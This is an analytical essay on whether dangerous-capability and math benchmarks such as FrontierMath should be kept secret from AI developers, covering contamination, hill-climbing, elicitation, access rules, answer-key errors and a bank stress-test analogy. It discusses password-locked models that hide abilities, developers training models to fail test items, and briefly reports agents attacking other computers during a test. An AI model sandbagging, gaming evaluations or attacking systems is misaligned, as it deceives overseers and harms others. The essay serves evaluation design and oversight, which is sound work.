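A developer that has a problem's statement but not its solution can run its best system under its own settings and send the answers to the benchmark's author for grading. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent 16 times under this arrangement, and Epoch graded the answers. However, a developer can still obtain solutions by paying mathematicians to solve the problems or waiting until its own models can. Withholding the statements too, as Epoch does for 20 of the Tier 4 problems, is safer.

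Epoch AI has compared scores on the two groups of problems several times. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the Tier 4 figures for GPT-5 Pro, and its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives those for GPT-5.2 Pro. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares both sets of problems.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (solved in either of two runs) | 11% | 25% |
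| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI correctly concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", but the 20 held-out problems may be easier than the other 28, which could mask an advantage from access. Comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's, such as Claude, would help. If Claude also scores twice as high on the held-out problems, they are easier, whereas if it scores about the same on both groups, access has apparently given OpenAI no advantage.

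The comparison in Tiers 1–3 is fairer, because Epoch chose the withheld solutions at random. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher where OpenAI had the solutions. Contamination would produce a gap in that direction, but this one isn't statistically significant. With 53 problems in one group and 237 in the other, the standard error of the difference is nearly 8 points, so only a gap of about 15 points would stand out clearly from chance. The result rules out wholesale memorization, which would have brought the 52% close to 100%, but it doesn't rule out a modest advantage from having the solutions.

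The 50 held-out problems were enough to catch a crude breach of OpenAI's promise, but too few to verify that OpenAI had gained no advantage. Experts would have to write several times as many problems to detect a 5-point gap in scores, and even then the comparison could miss training on problems in the same style.

### Scores since 2024

The next table shows FrontierMath's leading scores over time, along with OpenAI's and Epoch's results for o3. The 2026 figures for version 2 aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Epoch corrected or removed faulty problems in June and scores rose for all models.

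| Date | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | – |
| December 2024 | Over 25% (o3, OpenAI's figure) | – |
| April 2025 | About 10% (o3, Epoch's figure) | – |
| July 2025 | – | About 5% |
| October 2025 | 29% | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) |
| January 2026 | – | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| First half of 2026 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| June 2026, version 2 | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | 88% (Claude Fable 5) |
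| September 2026, version 2 | – | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The June scores come from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). They matter for the dispute because the leader was Anthropic, which did not share OpenAI's exclusive access. Anthropic's servers may have received the problem statements when Epoch tested its models, but Epoch did not give Anthropic the solutions. Evidently, a developer could get the top score without them. This shows that very high scores are not a sign of cheating, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI gained nothing from its access.

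The 97.6% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Version 2 has 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, so the score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated after 14 months. At launch, Epoch had thought that some of the problems might resist AI for decades.

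Keeping a problem secret didn't guarantee that a model would solve it the way its author intended. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Nobody had broken an access rule, and a stricter rule about the problem itself wouldn't have prevented the shortcut.

### What Epoch changed

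In January 2025 Epoch AI promised three changes:

- Contributors would be able to find out about industry funding and data access before they took part.
- Epoch would disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements publicly without waiting for someone to ask.
- It would give the public and contributors this information from the outset in its further work for OpenAI, which included the harder problems that became Tier 4.

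It also began contacting existing contributors individually to answer their concerns. It did not promise to stop taking money from developers or giving them access.

Epoch's public disclosure has improved. Its posts on GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 each state how many problems OpenAI has, and two of them give separate scores for the problems OpenAI has and those it doesn't. When xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), which describes the current version, is less exact. It mentions OpenAI's exclusive access to "a subset" of the problems but doesn't give the split after the June removals. Only the contributors can confirm whether Epoch now tells them everything before they start.

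Epoch has built another test with no answer key for a sponsor to hold. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) requires a model to prove or disprove one of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and the proof checker Lean verifies the result. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. Contamination is still possible, because much of a proof may already be in the published literature. But a developer that practiced on these conjectures until its model solved one would at least have produced new mathematics.

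## Should developers be allowed to run these tests themselves?

OpenAI's contract let it run most of FrontierMath whenever it liked. A developer with the same access to a dangerous-capability test may get an early warning that its model has become dangerous, but it may also use the test to improve the capability it measures.

### What developers can do that outsiders can't

A developer has its model for months before anyone else does, and it also has versions that don't refuse dangerous requests, so its own tests can give a much earlier warning. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra, for example, came almost four months before AISI published its supporting results. Early warning matters because a model can do harm before its release. Thieves might steal it, or it might attack other computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

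Developers can also afford much better elicitation. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss model before publishing the weights. Anyone can retrain a model once its weights are published, so OpenAI's researchers imitated an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking.

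The retrained model scored substantially higher on biology than the original, mostly because it no longer refused to answer and could browse the web. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on nearly every biology test, and o3 was below the company's "High" danger level. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group judged the retrained model to be below "High" too, and OpenAI released the original.

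An independent evaluator would struggle to pay for such training and wouldn't have OpenAI's training software. Even running a test can be expensive. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the cost of o3's ARC-AGI run at roughly $400,000, or two to three researchers' salaries at Epoch AI.

But developers don't always use these advantages. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should test versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. Only OpenAI had committed to this, and he found limited evidence that it was following through. One commenter, whose team began working on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, recalled warning then that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of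 them.

### How a test can help build what it measures

Much of AI research consists of trying changes and keeping the ones that work, and a good test makes it easier to tell which ones do. A team that wants to improve its model's hacking would find a hard hacking test very useful. Companies also sell security and biology tools, so a team could want such improvements without having bad intentions.

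Repeated use also makes a test less reliable. Using it to choose among versions of a model inflates the score, and the developer's staff learn what the items look like and may unintentionally write training tasks that resemble them.

A hard test becomes more useful for training as models get closer to passing it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers in early 2026 about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the graded results. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. If every attempt fails, all the attempts get the same grade and the model has nothing to learn from. A test therefore becomes a good training target once the first models begin to succeed at it, which is also when people most need it as a warning.

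### The exchange after the FrontierMath disclosure

Researchers argued about this on LessWrong in January 2025. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained on them, and was more concerned about how often the company could run the test. The mathematician saw no problem with Epoch AI running a private benchmark only on new releases, but thought that letting OpenAI run it at will would make it a bit easier for the company to keep adjusting a model until its score rose.

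A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, another post there, said that testing a finished model shows a company how far it has got, while testing many small models and unfinished versions helps it decide what to try next. The commenter thought most progress came from such experiments. Some contributors had probably believed they were helping to build "bright line warning signs", and a promise not to train on the problems did not prevent their use in guiding research.

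*Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* describes another way OpenAI could have used FrontierMath's solutions without training on them, though it doesn't claim that OpenAI did so. Developers sometimes train a second model to grade the individual steps of an argument, and OpenAI could have used the solutions to check whether such a grader worked.

Skeptics replied that OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for these purposes or, if it needed harder ones, hire mathematicians itself, which might take a little longer. One commenter roughly estimated that FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million to make, which is very little for OpenAI. Another participant accepted that the benchmark might speed up AI progress but guessed that the benefit of informing the world outweighed that.

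One suggested compromise was for Epoch to keep most of the problems private and occasionally grade answers that OpenAI sent in. OpenAI would still get a credible score but couldn't use the benchmark in its daily experiments.

The two sides mostly agreed that a good test helps research, but they disagreed about how much worse off a developer would be if it had its own test.

### What would settle it

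An experiment could measure how much a developer gains from running an outside test. A company would give two research teams the same starting model and budget. One team could run the outside test whenever it liked, while the other could use only tests it had written itself. An evaluator would then give both teams' models a new test of the same ability. If the models did equally well, access to the outside test helped little. The company's records of how often it ran the test, and what it changed afterward, would also be useful evidence.

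Epoch AI's held-out problems can't show whether OpenAI used FrontierMath to find better training methods, because those methods would have improved its models' results on the held-out problems too. Claude Fable 5's lead in June 2026 shows that OpenAI's access wasn't decisive, but the access could still have saved OpenAI some time in 2025.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers including several at Apple, provides better evidence. They trained more than 500 models on web pages chosen for their similarity to benchmark questions. To keep the results valid, they matched pages only to the benchmarks' practice questions and filtered the real test questions out of the training data. When they targeted ten standard benchmarks, choosing better pages improved the models as much as training with up to 2.1 times the computing power.

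They then chose pages by their similarity to 39 other benchmarks and tested models trained on those pages on the original ten. These models still did at least as well as models trained on pages chosen by a strong existing method. So a developer can benefit from targeting a benchmark even if it never trains on the benchmark's items, but a broad collection of other benchmarks is a fairly good substitute. The study's relevance here is limited because the models were small, the benchmarks measured common abilities, and the method needed example questions rather than repeated scores.

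Two co-founders of OpenAI have said that benchmarks influence training. Andrej Karpathy wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that companies' teams inevitably build training tasks close to the benchmarks, and he called training on the test set "a new art form". In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever said that people choosing training tasks "take inspiration from the evals" because they want good scores at release, though he thought they did it inadvertently. Neither man named a company or mentioned tests of dangerous capabilities.

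In a more direct example, Barber and Denain found that Prime Intellect has offered bounties for building training tasks for AI models. Some of these tasks were based on well-known benchmarks, and others on the nanoGPT speedrun, which the company also uses to test models' ability to do AI research. The same test can therefore both measure and train that ability.

Their interviews also support the skeptics, because developers buy training tasks in bulk. One supplier's employee estimated that orders for reinforcement learning exceeded orders for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to 1. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, so a thousand of them would cost at most about $2 million. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. OpenAI also writes its own hard tests, such as FrontierScience, which it made when models were nearing the maximum scores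 on older science benchmarks, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test* reports.

For mathematics and programming, then, the skeptics are probably right that withholding one more test makes little difference. Tests that need rare expertise are harder to replace. For its biology test TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked PhD-level experts to write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. They submitted more than 100, and 52 were good enough to keep. AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy network. But OpenAI did build its biology test, so withholding a test probably delays a rich developer by months rather than years. A few months could still matter, because a company may need about that long to install safeguards.

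### Practicing without spoiling the test

Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, makes the question harder. A model that has never practiced a type of task can seem much less able than it is, so testers get the best estimate of its ability by training it on similar tasks first. But if it trains on the test's own items and answers, its score no longer measures that ability.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, measured how much practice matters. They compared the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had trained further. In published results, the further-trained versions scored 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then let all the models practice. Each model first trained on one question with its answer, and then on the test questions without their answers. It tried each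 question many times, and the training rewarded whichever answer came up most often. After this the gap almost disappeared. Apparently the original model had most of the ability already. (A version trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did keep a lead.)

Wang and Heckel checked whether the models had only adapted to particular questions by splitting a 500-question test in half, letting the models practice on one half and testing them on both. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. But both halves had the same style, so the check can't show whether the improvement extends to other kinds of mathematics.

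This result suggests that tests run during training can miss dangerous capabilities. An unfinished model has usually had little training in following instructions or using tools, so it may fail a test that it could pass after a little more training. A developer that tests unfinished models every night may therefore get many falsely reassuring results.

Keeping the practice tasks separate from the test greatly reduces the conflict. To study hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high school, college and other competitions. They used a different set of challenges, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They kept professional-level challenges for the final score, so that a lucky stopping point couldn't inflate it. They also blocked websites with solutions to the challenges. The training improved the professional-level score slightly, by less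 than the margin of error.

In biology, OpenAI researchers had o3 insert errors into published laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find the errors. These exercises closely resembled parts of the biology tests. On TroubleshootingBench, a final test whose protocols weren't online, gpt-oss still did worse than human experts at finding what had gone wrong.

A model that fails even after practicing on many similar exercises probably lacks the ability, but one that passes may have learned only the style of the exercises, as Olmo 3 seems to have done with MuSR's puzzles. An evaluator can therefore give a rule-in test before any special practice, when a pass is strong evidence of the ability. If the model fails, the evaluator can let it practice and then test it again on new items.

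Testers may need to try several kinds of elicitation, especially if a model is hiding an ability. Greenblatt (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability. Greenblatt warns that this may be unreliable when nobody can provide good demonstrations, for instance because the model is better at the task than any human.

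Newer results are less encouraging. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), one password-locked model got 51% of the answers right when its prompt included five worked examples, but only about 20% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model that hid its ability in a different way got only 27% with five examples, but up to 58% after fine-tuning. A tester who relied on either method alone would have badly underestimated one of the models. On a practice set, testers can try every method as often as they like, then use only the best ones on the held-out set.

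Someone also has to make sure that the practice tasks don't overlap with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks that were the same in substance. If the test is kept secret from the developer, the developer has to give its practice tasks to the evaluator, who makes the comparison instead.

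### How much each result gives away

An access rule can limit both how often a developer gets results and how detailed they are. The effects of both limits can be compared in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A pass-or-fail result contains at most 1 bit, so ten of them reveal at most 10 bits. A total score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it contains at most log₂(101), or about 6.7, bits, and ten scores reveal at most 67. An item-by-item report on 100 items contains up to 100 bits, so ten reports reveal up to 1,000.

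A developer can't work out the full answer key to 100 four-choice questions from ten pass-or-fail results, because the key contains 200 bits and each result gives at most one. If the developer is told which answers were correct, it can work out the key in three runs by answering "A" to every question, then "B", then "C", since any question it got wrong all three times must have the answer "D".

Reporting fewer bits per test also leaves less room for luck to inflate a score. Suppose a developer follows a fixed plan that uses each pass or fail result to choose what to try next. Ten results can come out in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, so the developer can end up with at most 1,024 different models. If the test's 100 items are independent, the chance that a given model scores at least 25 points above its true level is at most e^(−2 × 100 × 0.25²), or about 4 in a million. The chance that this happens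 to any of the 1,024 models is below 0.4%. If the developer instead sees the result for every item, ten reports can come out in up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and the same calculation gives no useful limit.

The real leakage is often smaller. If a model has only a 5% chance of passing, a pass-or-fail result reveals about 0.3 bits on average, because the model was already likely to fail.

But the count of bits in the results omits the questions, which reach the developer's servers if the evaluator tests the model there. By a common rough estimate, English contains one bit per letter, so 100 questions of 500 letters each contain about 50,000 bits. Returning only a pass or fail protects the test much better if the developer can't keep a record of the questions.

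### Five rules compared

Suppose a model becomes dangerous in week 9 of a 20-week training run, and the company plans to release it in week 24. A 100-item test detects the danger whenever someone runs it with good elicitation. The table compares five access rules.

| Rule | First warning | Elicitation | Leakage through the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer access; the evaluator tests the released product | Week 24 or later | Weak, because the safeguards are on | 1 bit if the evaluator publishes a pass or fail |
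| The evaluator runs the test once per release | Week 22, if testing takes place two weeks before release | Good if the developer supplies its strongest versions | 1 bit for a pass or fail, up to 100 for a full report |
| The evaluator runs it on request, here every two weeks, and returns only pass or fail | Week 10 | Good if the developer has a practice set | Up to 10 bits |
| The developer gets ten full runs, here one every two weeks | Week 10 | Strong | Up to 1,000 bits, and the developer has the questions |
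| The developer uses it freely and promises not to train on it | Week 9 | Strongest | No limit |

Denying developers any access protects the test best, but the warning then comes after the public already has the model. That makes it a poor rule for a test that is supposed to prevent a release, though it is acceptable for a benchmark that tracks general progress.

The FrontierMath contributor thought one run per release was harmless. It does little to help a company hill-climb, but in the example the company has a dangerous model on its computers for 13 weeks before anyone finds out. The company then has two weeks to install safeguards or delay the release.

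Testing on request gives the warning in the same week as ten full runs and leaks a hundredth as much through the results. But a bare "fail" doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability or its software crashed, so the evaluator has to read the transcripts and repeat broken runs. The developer also can't tell how close the model came to passing. The evaluator could add a lower cutoff as an early alarm, which would make three results possible and raise the maximum leakage from ten runs to about 16 bits.

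A developer that learns only whether each version passed or failed can still submit 20 versions and release one that failed to show the dangerous capability. To prevent this, a pass by any version should trigger precautions for all closely related versions, including those that failed. The evaluator also needs enough staff to run a hard test every two weeks, perhaps for several companies at once.

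With ten full runs, the developer can see where its model got stuck and improve the elicitation. But once the developer has the test on its own computers, outsiders can't count the runs, so a cap of ten depends on its honesty as much as a promise not to train on the test does.

Letting developers run the tests freely gives the earliest warning and the best chance to find mistakes in the elicitation. But a developer that promises not to train on a test can still hill-climb on it, using the scores to choose between research ideas. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* proposes a written agreement that covers validation and evaluation as well as training. Such an agreement could forbid hill-climbing, but outsiders would find it even harder to detect than training on the test items, because it leaves no test material in the training data. Free use suits a practice set much better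 than a scarce held-out test, since developers are supposed to train on practice tasks and authors can replace those that are no longer useful.

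## What does keeping a test secret cost?

People who can't see a test can't find its mistakes, and FrontierMath had many. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a notice dated May 11, 2026, reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and released a corrected version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together, these made up 42% of the benchmark's 350 problems.

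At the launch in November 2024, Epoch estimated from second reviews of a random sample that only about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. If the true share was already 42%, even a sample of 20 problems should have contained about eight faulty ones, so bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the low estimate. Problems written after the launch may have been worse, and Epoch may have counted smaller errors in 2026. But the 2024 reviewers probably missed many errors, because properly checking a problem that takes a specialist days to solve can also take days.

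Publishing the problems would probably have exposed some of the errors sooner, though perhaps only by months. In late 2024 the leading models solved almost none of the problems, so when a model disagreed with the answer key, the model was almost always wrong. By early 2026 the best model was solving about half of Tiers 1–3, so disagreements had become worth investigating. If the problems had been public, any mathematician or rival company could have investigated the disagreements.

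Errors also go uncorrected for years in public tests, as they did in ImageNet's labels. OpenAI had the answers to most of FrontierMath, yet the errors were still there when Epoch began its review. Letting more people see a test helps only if some of them have the time and a reason to check it.

A benchmark author can do some of this checking without publishing anything. FrontierMath's answers are very hard to guess, so two models will rarely give the same wrong answer by chance. If models from different companies give the same answer and it differs from the key, the author should recheck the key. For a dangerous-capability test, though, this usually means sending the questions to the companies that host the models.

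### How errors affect a danger threshold

According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. That is fairly reassuring for anyone using the benchmark to compare models. But a danger threshold depends on the score itself, so a model that loses points for correct answers looks safer than it is.

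Suppose a third of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong and no model's answer matches a wrong one. A perfect model would then score 67%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and would have scored about 58% with a key this bad. If the alarm were set at 60%, a model would have to solve 90% of the correctly keyed items to trigger it.

The errors are hardest to notice while models are weak. A model that can solve 3% of the items would score 2%, and nobody would care about the difference. The gap grows as models improve, so it is widest for the models most likely to be dangerous.

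Some errors raise scores instead and lead to false alarms, for example when a grading program accepts answers it should reject. On tests with complicated answers, though, most errors in the key will lower the scores of capable models and barely affect the others. The author can check for an artificial ceiling by having experts who didn't write the items take the test. If those experts agree with each other but can't score above 65%, errors in the key are probably the cause.

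### A model of secret tests for banks

Secrecy can also change how a company behaves before the test. Economists have studied this for bank stress tests, in which a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks this way, and the results affect how much capital they must hold to absorb losses.

Leitner and Williams (*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, 2020) ask whether the regulator should show banks the models it uses for these estimates. In their setting, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough rating from its own model. The bank wants to buy the risky asset whatever its quality, because others bear part of the damage if it fails. Society benefits from the purchase only if the asset is good enough.

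The regulator first announces the pass mark and whether it will reveal its rating. The bank then chooses, and the regulator runs the test. A bank with the safe asset always passes. A bank with the risky asset passes if the rating is high enough; otherwise it has to switch to the safe asset and suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price. If *p* is the bank's chance of passing, *u* its profit from the risky asset and *c* its cost of failing, it buys the risky asset when

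*p* × *u* − (1 − *p*) × *c* ≥ 0.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Of 100 banks, 50 are considering a good risky asset, worth $10 million to society, and 50 a bad one, which costs society $20 million. Either would bring the bank a profit of $7 million. The regulator's model rates the assets green, amber or red:

| Asset | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 good assets | 25 | 20 | 5 |
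| 50 bad assets | 5 | 15 | 30 |

A hard test passes only green assets, and an easy test passes green and amber ones. The next table gives society's total gain, in millions of dollars, when failing costs a bank $10 million and when it costs $4 million.

| Test | Failing costs $10 million | Failing costs $4 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, ratings disclosed | 150 | 150 |
| Easy, ratings disclosed | 50 | 50 |
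| Hard, ratings secret | 0 | 250 |
| Easy, ratings secret | 450 | 50 |
| Easy, banks learn only whether their asset is green | 350 | 350 |

If the regulator discloses the ratings, every bank with a passing asset buys it. On the hard test, banks buy 25 good assets and 5 bad ones. The banks that buy the 5 bad assets are gaming the test, since they know the regulator's model has overrated those assets.

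Now suppose the ratings are secret and failing costs $10 million. A bank with a good asset has only a 50% chance of passing the hard test. It would expect to lose $1.5 million, so it stays with the safe asset, and society loses a worthwhile investment. The same bank has a 90% chance of passing the easy test, so it goes ahead. A bank with a bad asset has a 40% chance of passing the easy test and still stays with the safe asset. The easy secret test therefore results in 45 good investments and no bad ones.

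Leitner and Williams prove more generally that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, the best secret test always beats full disclosure. Secrecy makes banks cautious, and lowering the pass mark keeps them from being too cautious.

Partial disclosure can do better still when failing is cheap. If failing costs $4 million, banks with bad assets will gamble on the easy secret test. The regulator could switch to the hard test, but that fails 20 good assets with amber ratings. Or it could keep the easy test and tell each bank only whether its asset is green. A bank with a bad asset that isn't green then has a one-in-three chance of passing, too low to justify the gamble. The drawback is that the 5 banks with bad green assets know they will pass.

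This works only if the regulator keeps its promise to announce every green rating. It would be tempted to stay silent about some, because banks behave more cautiously when they haven't heard good news.

The case for secrecy also weakens when banks differ a lot but must meet the same pass mark. Suppose failing would cost half the banks nothing and ruin the other half. If the test is secret, the first group buys everything and the second buys nothing, so society gains at most $75 million, while full disclosure still yields $150 million.

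### What carries over to AI developers

In the AI version, the risky choice is to release a model without stronger safeguards. A developer has reasons to take more risk than is good for the public, and it usually knows more about its model than an outside evaluator. If it can see that a test underrates its model's danger, it can release the model anyway. If it can't see the test, it may hold back a useful, harmless model for fear of an unexpected result. So both problems in the bank example are plausible for AI.

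Unlike the bank, which can choose its asset but can't change how the regulator's model rates it, an AI developer that has the test items can change its model's result by training the model to fail them. Leitner and Williams therefore leave out what may be the greatest danger of disclosing an AI test.

They also leave out a benefit of disclosure, because in their setting revealing the regulator's model never improves it. This omission is serious, given FrontierMath's 147 faulty problems. They compare disclosure and secrecy for a test of fixed quality, but a benchmark author also has to consider how many errors outsiders would find.

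A bank regulator can make its test easier to encourage good investments, but an evaluator who lowers the pass mark for releasing a model that might help someone build a biological weapon accepts more risk of a catastrophe. Developers also differ in how they respond to a failed test. A company in a close race may see it as a minor nuisance, while a cautious one may delay its product for months. In the bank model, such differences favor disclosure.

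Failing must also have consequences, or keeping the test secret gives a developer no reason to be careful. In the bank model, the regulator makes a bank change its plans if it fails the test, but most external AI evaluators have no such power. Even without consequences, secrecy still protects the score from being inflated by training on the test.

In theory, keeping a test secret may also lead companies to find out more for themselves. Leitner and Williams point out that if a bank has to pay to learn its asset's true quality, it may do so only when the regulator's rating is secret. Similarly, a developer that can run a respected outside test may stop writing its own, and then no one may notice the dangers that the outside test misses.

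### The Federal Reserve moves toward disclosure

The Federal Reserve originally described its stress-test models only broadly. Its governor Daniel Tarullo argued in 2016 that with full disclosure, banks would take on more of the risks that the models captured badly. In February 2019 the Federal Reserve (2019) announced that it would publish significantly more information about the models, including some equations and illustrations of how they treat made-up loan portfolios, but not the full models.

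The Fed went much further in October 2025. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing full documentation of the models every year and inviting comments on important changes and on each year's recession scenario. The Fed released the documentation for the 2026 models with the proposal. Miran (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, supported the change, arguing that the test had never faced the scrutiny that disclosure and public comment would bring.

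The main opponent was another governor, Michael Barr. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that banks would move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and would invest less in judging risks themselves. He also warned that lengthy reviews would slow the changes needed to keep the models up to date with new products. He stressed that once the Fed had published the details, it couldn't take them back unless the models later changed substantially.

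Barr's most useful point for AI tests is that comments could push the test in one direction. Banks will object when a model overstates their losses and keep quiet when it understates them. Suppose a dangerous-capability test has 100 items, and it marks 10 correct answers as wrong and 10 wrong answers as correct. The mistakes cancel out, so a model that should score 60% still scores 60%. If its developer wants a low score and reports only the 10 wrong answers marked as correct, the corrected score is 50%. A test author who invites corrections from developers should also have someone look for errors that developers have no reason to report.

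Barr thought this pressure was already visible in 2025. The Fed proposed changes to three groups of models that would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion, though it expected a change to a fourth model to offset most of this. But the Fed proposed these changes before the public had commented, so they are better evidence of what the board wanted than of the effect of disclosure.

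There is better evidence that openness delays updates to a test. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) explains that the Board mostly reused its 2025 models for the 2026 test while it reviewed comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) objected to a related proposal to freeze banks' stress-based capital requirements at levels he considered outdated. Some of this delay may not recur, since the Fed was opening all its models to comment at once.

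On September 30, 2026, the board approved the final rules by 6 votes to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr dissenting. The final rules largely follow the 2025 proposals (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028, and it expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Industry groups, which had sued for more transparency in December 2024, welcomed the rules. The Fed hasn't yet run a test under them, so nobody knows how much gaming they will cause.

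The Fed's choice is a weak precedent for giving AI developers their test items. A bank can exploit a disclosed model only by buying and selling assets, which regulators can observe. But a developer can train on test items within hours without leaving any sign visible to outsiders.

### Replication and public trust

When OpenAI and Epoch got very different scores for o3 on FrontierMath, outsiders couldn't run the benchmark to find out why. Similarly, anyone who doubts AISI's Zero Energy results has to rely on AISI's own description, even for how much the setup error mattered. The more a government or company wants to do based on a secret test, the more people will want to check it, especially if the consequences are bad for them.

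Authors can recover part of this trust by letting a few independent reviewers see some of the items under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers don't need to see many. If 42% of the items are faulty and a reviewer checks 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one error is over 99%, provided the reviewer recognizes faulty items. If reviewers spot only one faulty item in eight, which would explain the gap between Epoch's two estimates, the chance falls to about 40%. Paying for a few very thorough checks would therefore be better than paying for many quick ones. Reviewers should also choose the items themselves or draw them at random, so that the author can't show them only the best.

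Publishing a test's methods helps people judge how well it elicits a model's abilities. Epoch AI publishes the full FrontierMath prompt, the code and the limits on each run, without revealing any private problems. A model gets at most a million tokens per problem, and each piece of Python code it runs has to finish within 30 seconds. Readers can see that a model might fail because it ran out of time or tokens, and could ask Epoch to rerun the test with higher limits.

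Sample items show what a score means more clearly than a description does. Epoch has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems, with records of models' attempts at them. But developers may concentrate on whatever resembles the samples. Leitner and Williams describe the same risk for the Fed's made-up loan portfolios, where banks may crowd into similar portfolios because they know how the test will treat them. In AI, samples make it easier to write close copies of the hidden items. A test's author can limit this by publishing few samples and including hidden items in several other formats.

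Once a test is saturated or replaced, its author can release the old items so that outsiders can check past results. This would suit FrontierMath's Tier 4, although Epoch would need OpenAI's agreement for the problems that OpenAI owns. However, the check comes late. If people discover in 2028 that a 2026 danger test had a bad answer key, the developer will have released the tested model long before. Authors could shorten the delay by retiring a random tenth of the items each year and writing replacements. For a 300-item test, outsiders would then have 30 items to check each year. With an error rate of 42%, about 13 of those would be faulty, enough to make the problem obvious.

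Tests without an answer key can be much more open from the start. Epoch AI (2026) lists every problem since solved in FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 unsolved conjectures. For solutions from its own attempts, it links to the computer-checked proof and the transcript where these are public. By late October, 17 problems had solutions. Models trained later may learn those solutions, so Epoch also compares the solution dates with the models' training cutoffs. Openness still makes the test less useful over time, but anyone can see how many of its problems have been solved.

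### What an author can publish

An author who has to keep a test secret can still release a good deal. The table separates the risk of spoiling the test from the risk of spreading dangerous knowledge.

| Material | Risk of spoiling the test | Information hazard | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat, the pass mark and the consequences | Small | Usually small, if described in general terms | Before testing |
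| The prompt, tools and limits on time and computing | Small | Usually none | Before testing |
| The number of items, who checked them and the errors found | None | None | With the results |
| A dated log of corrections, without the items' text | Very small | None | With each correction |
| A few sample items | Developers can write close copies | Avoidable with harmless examples | Before testing |
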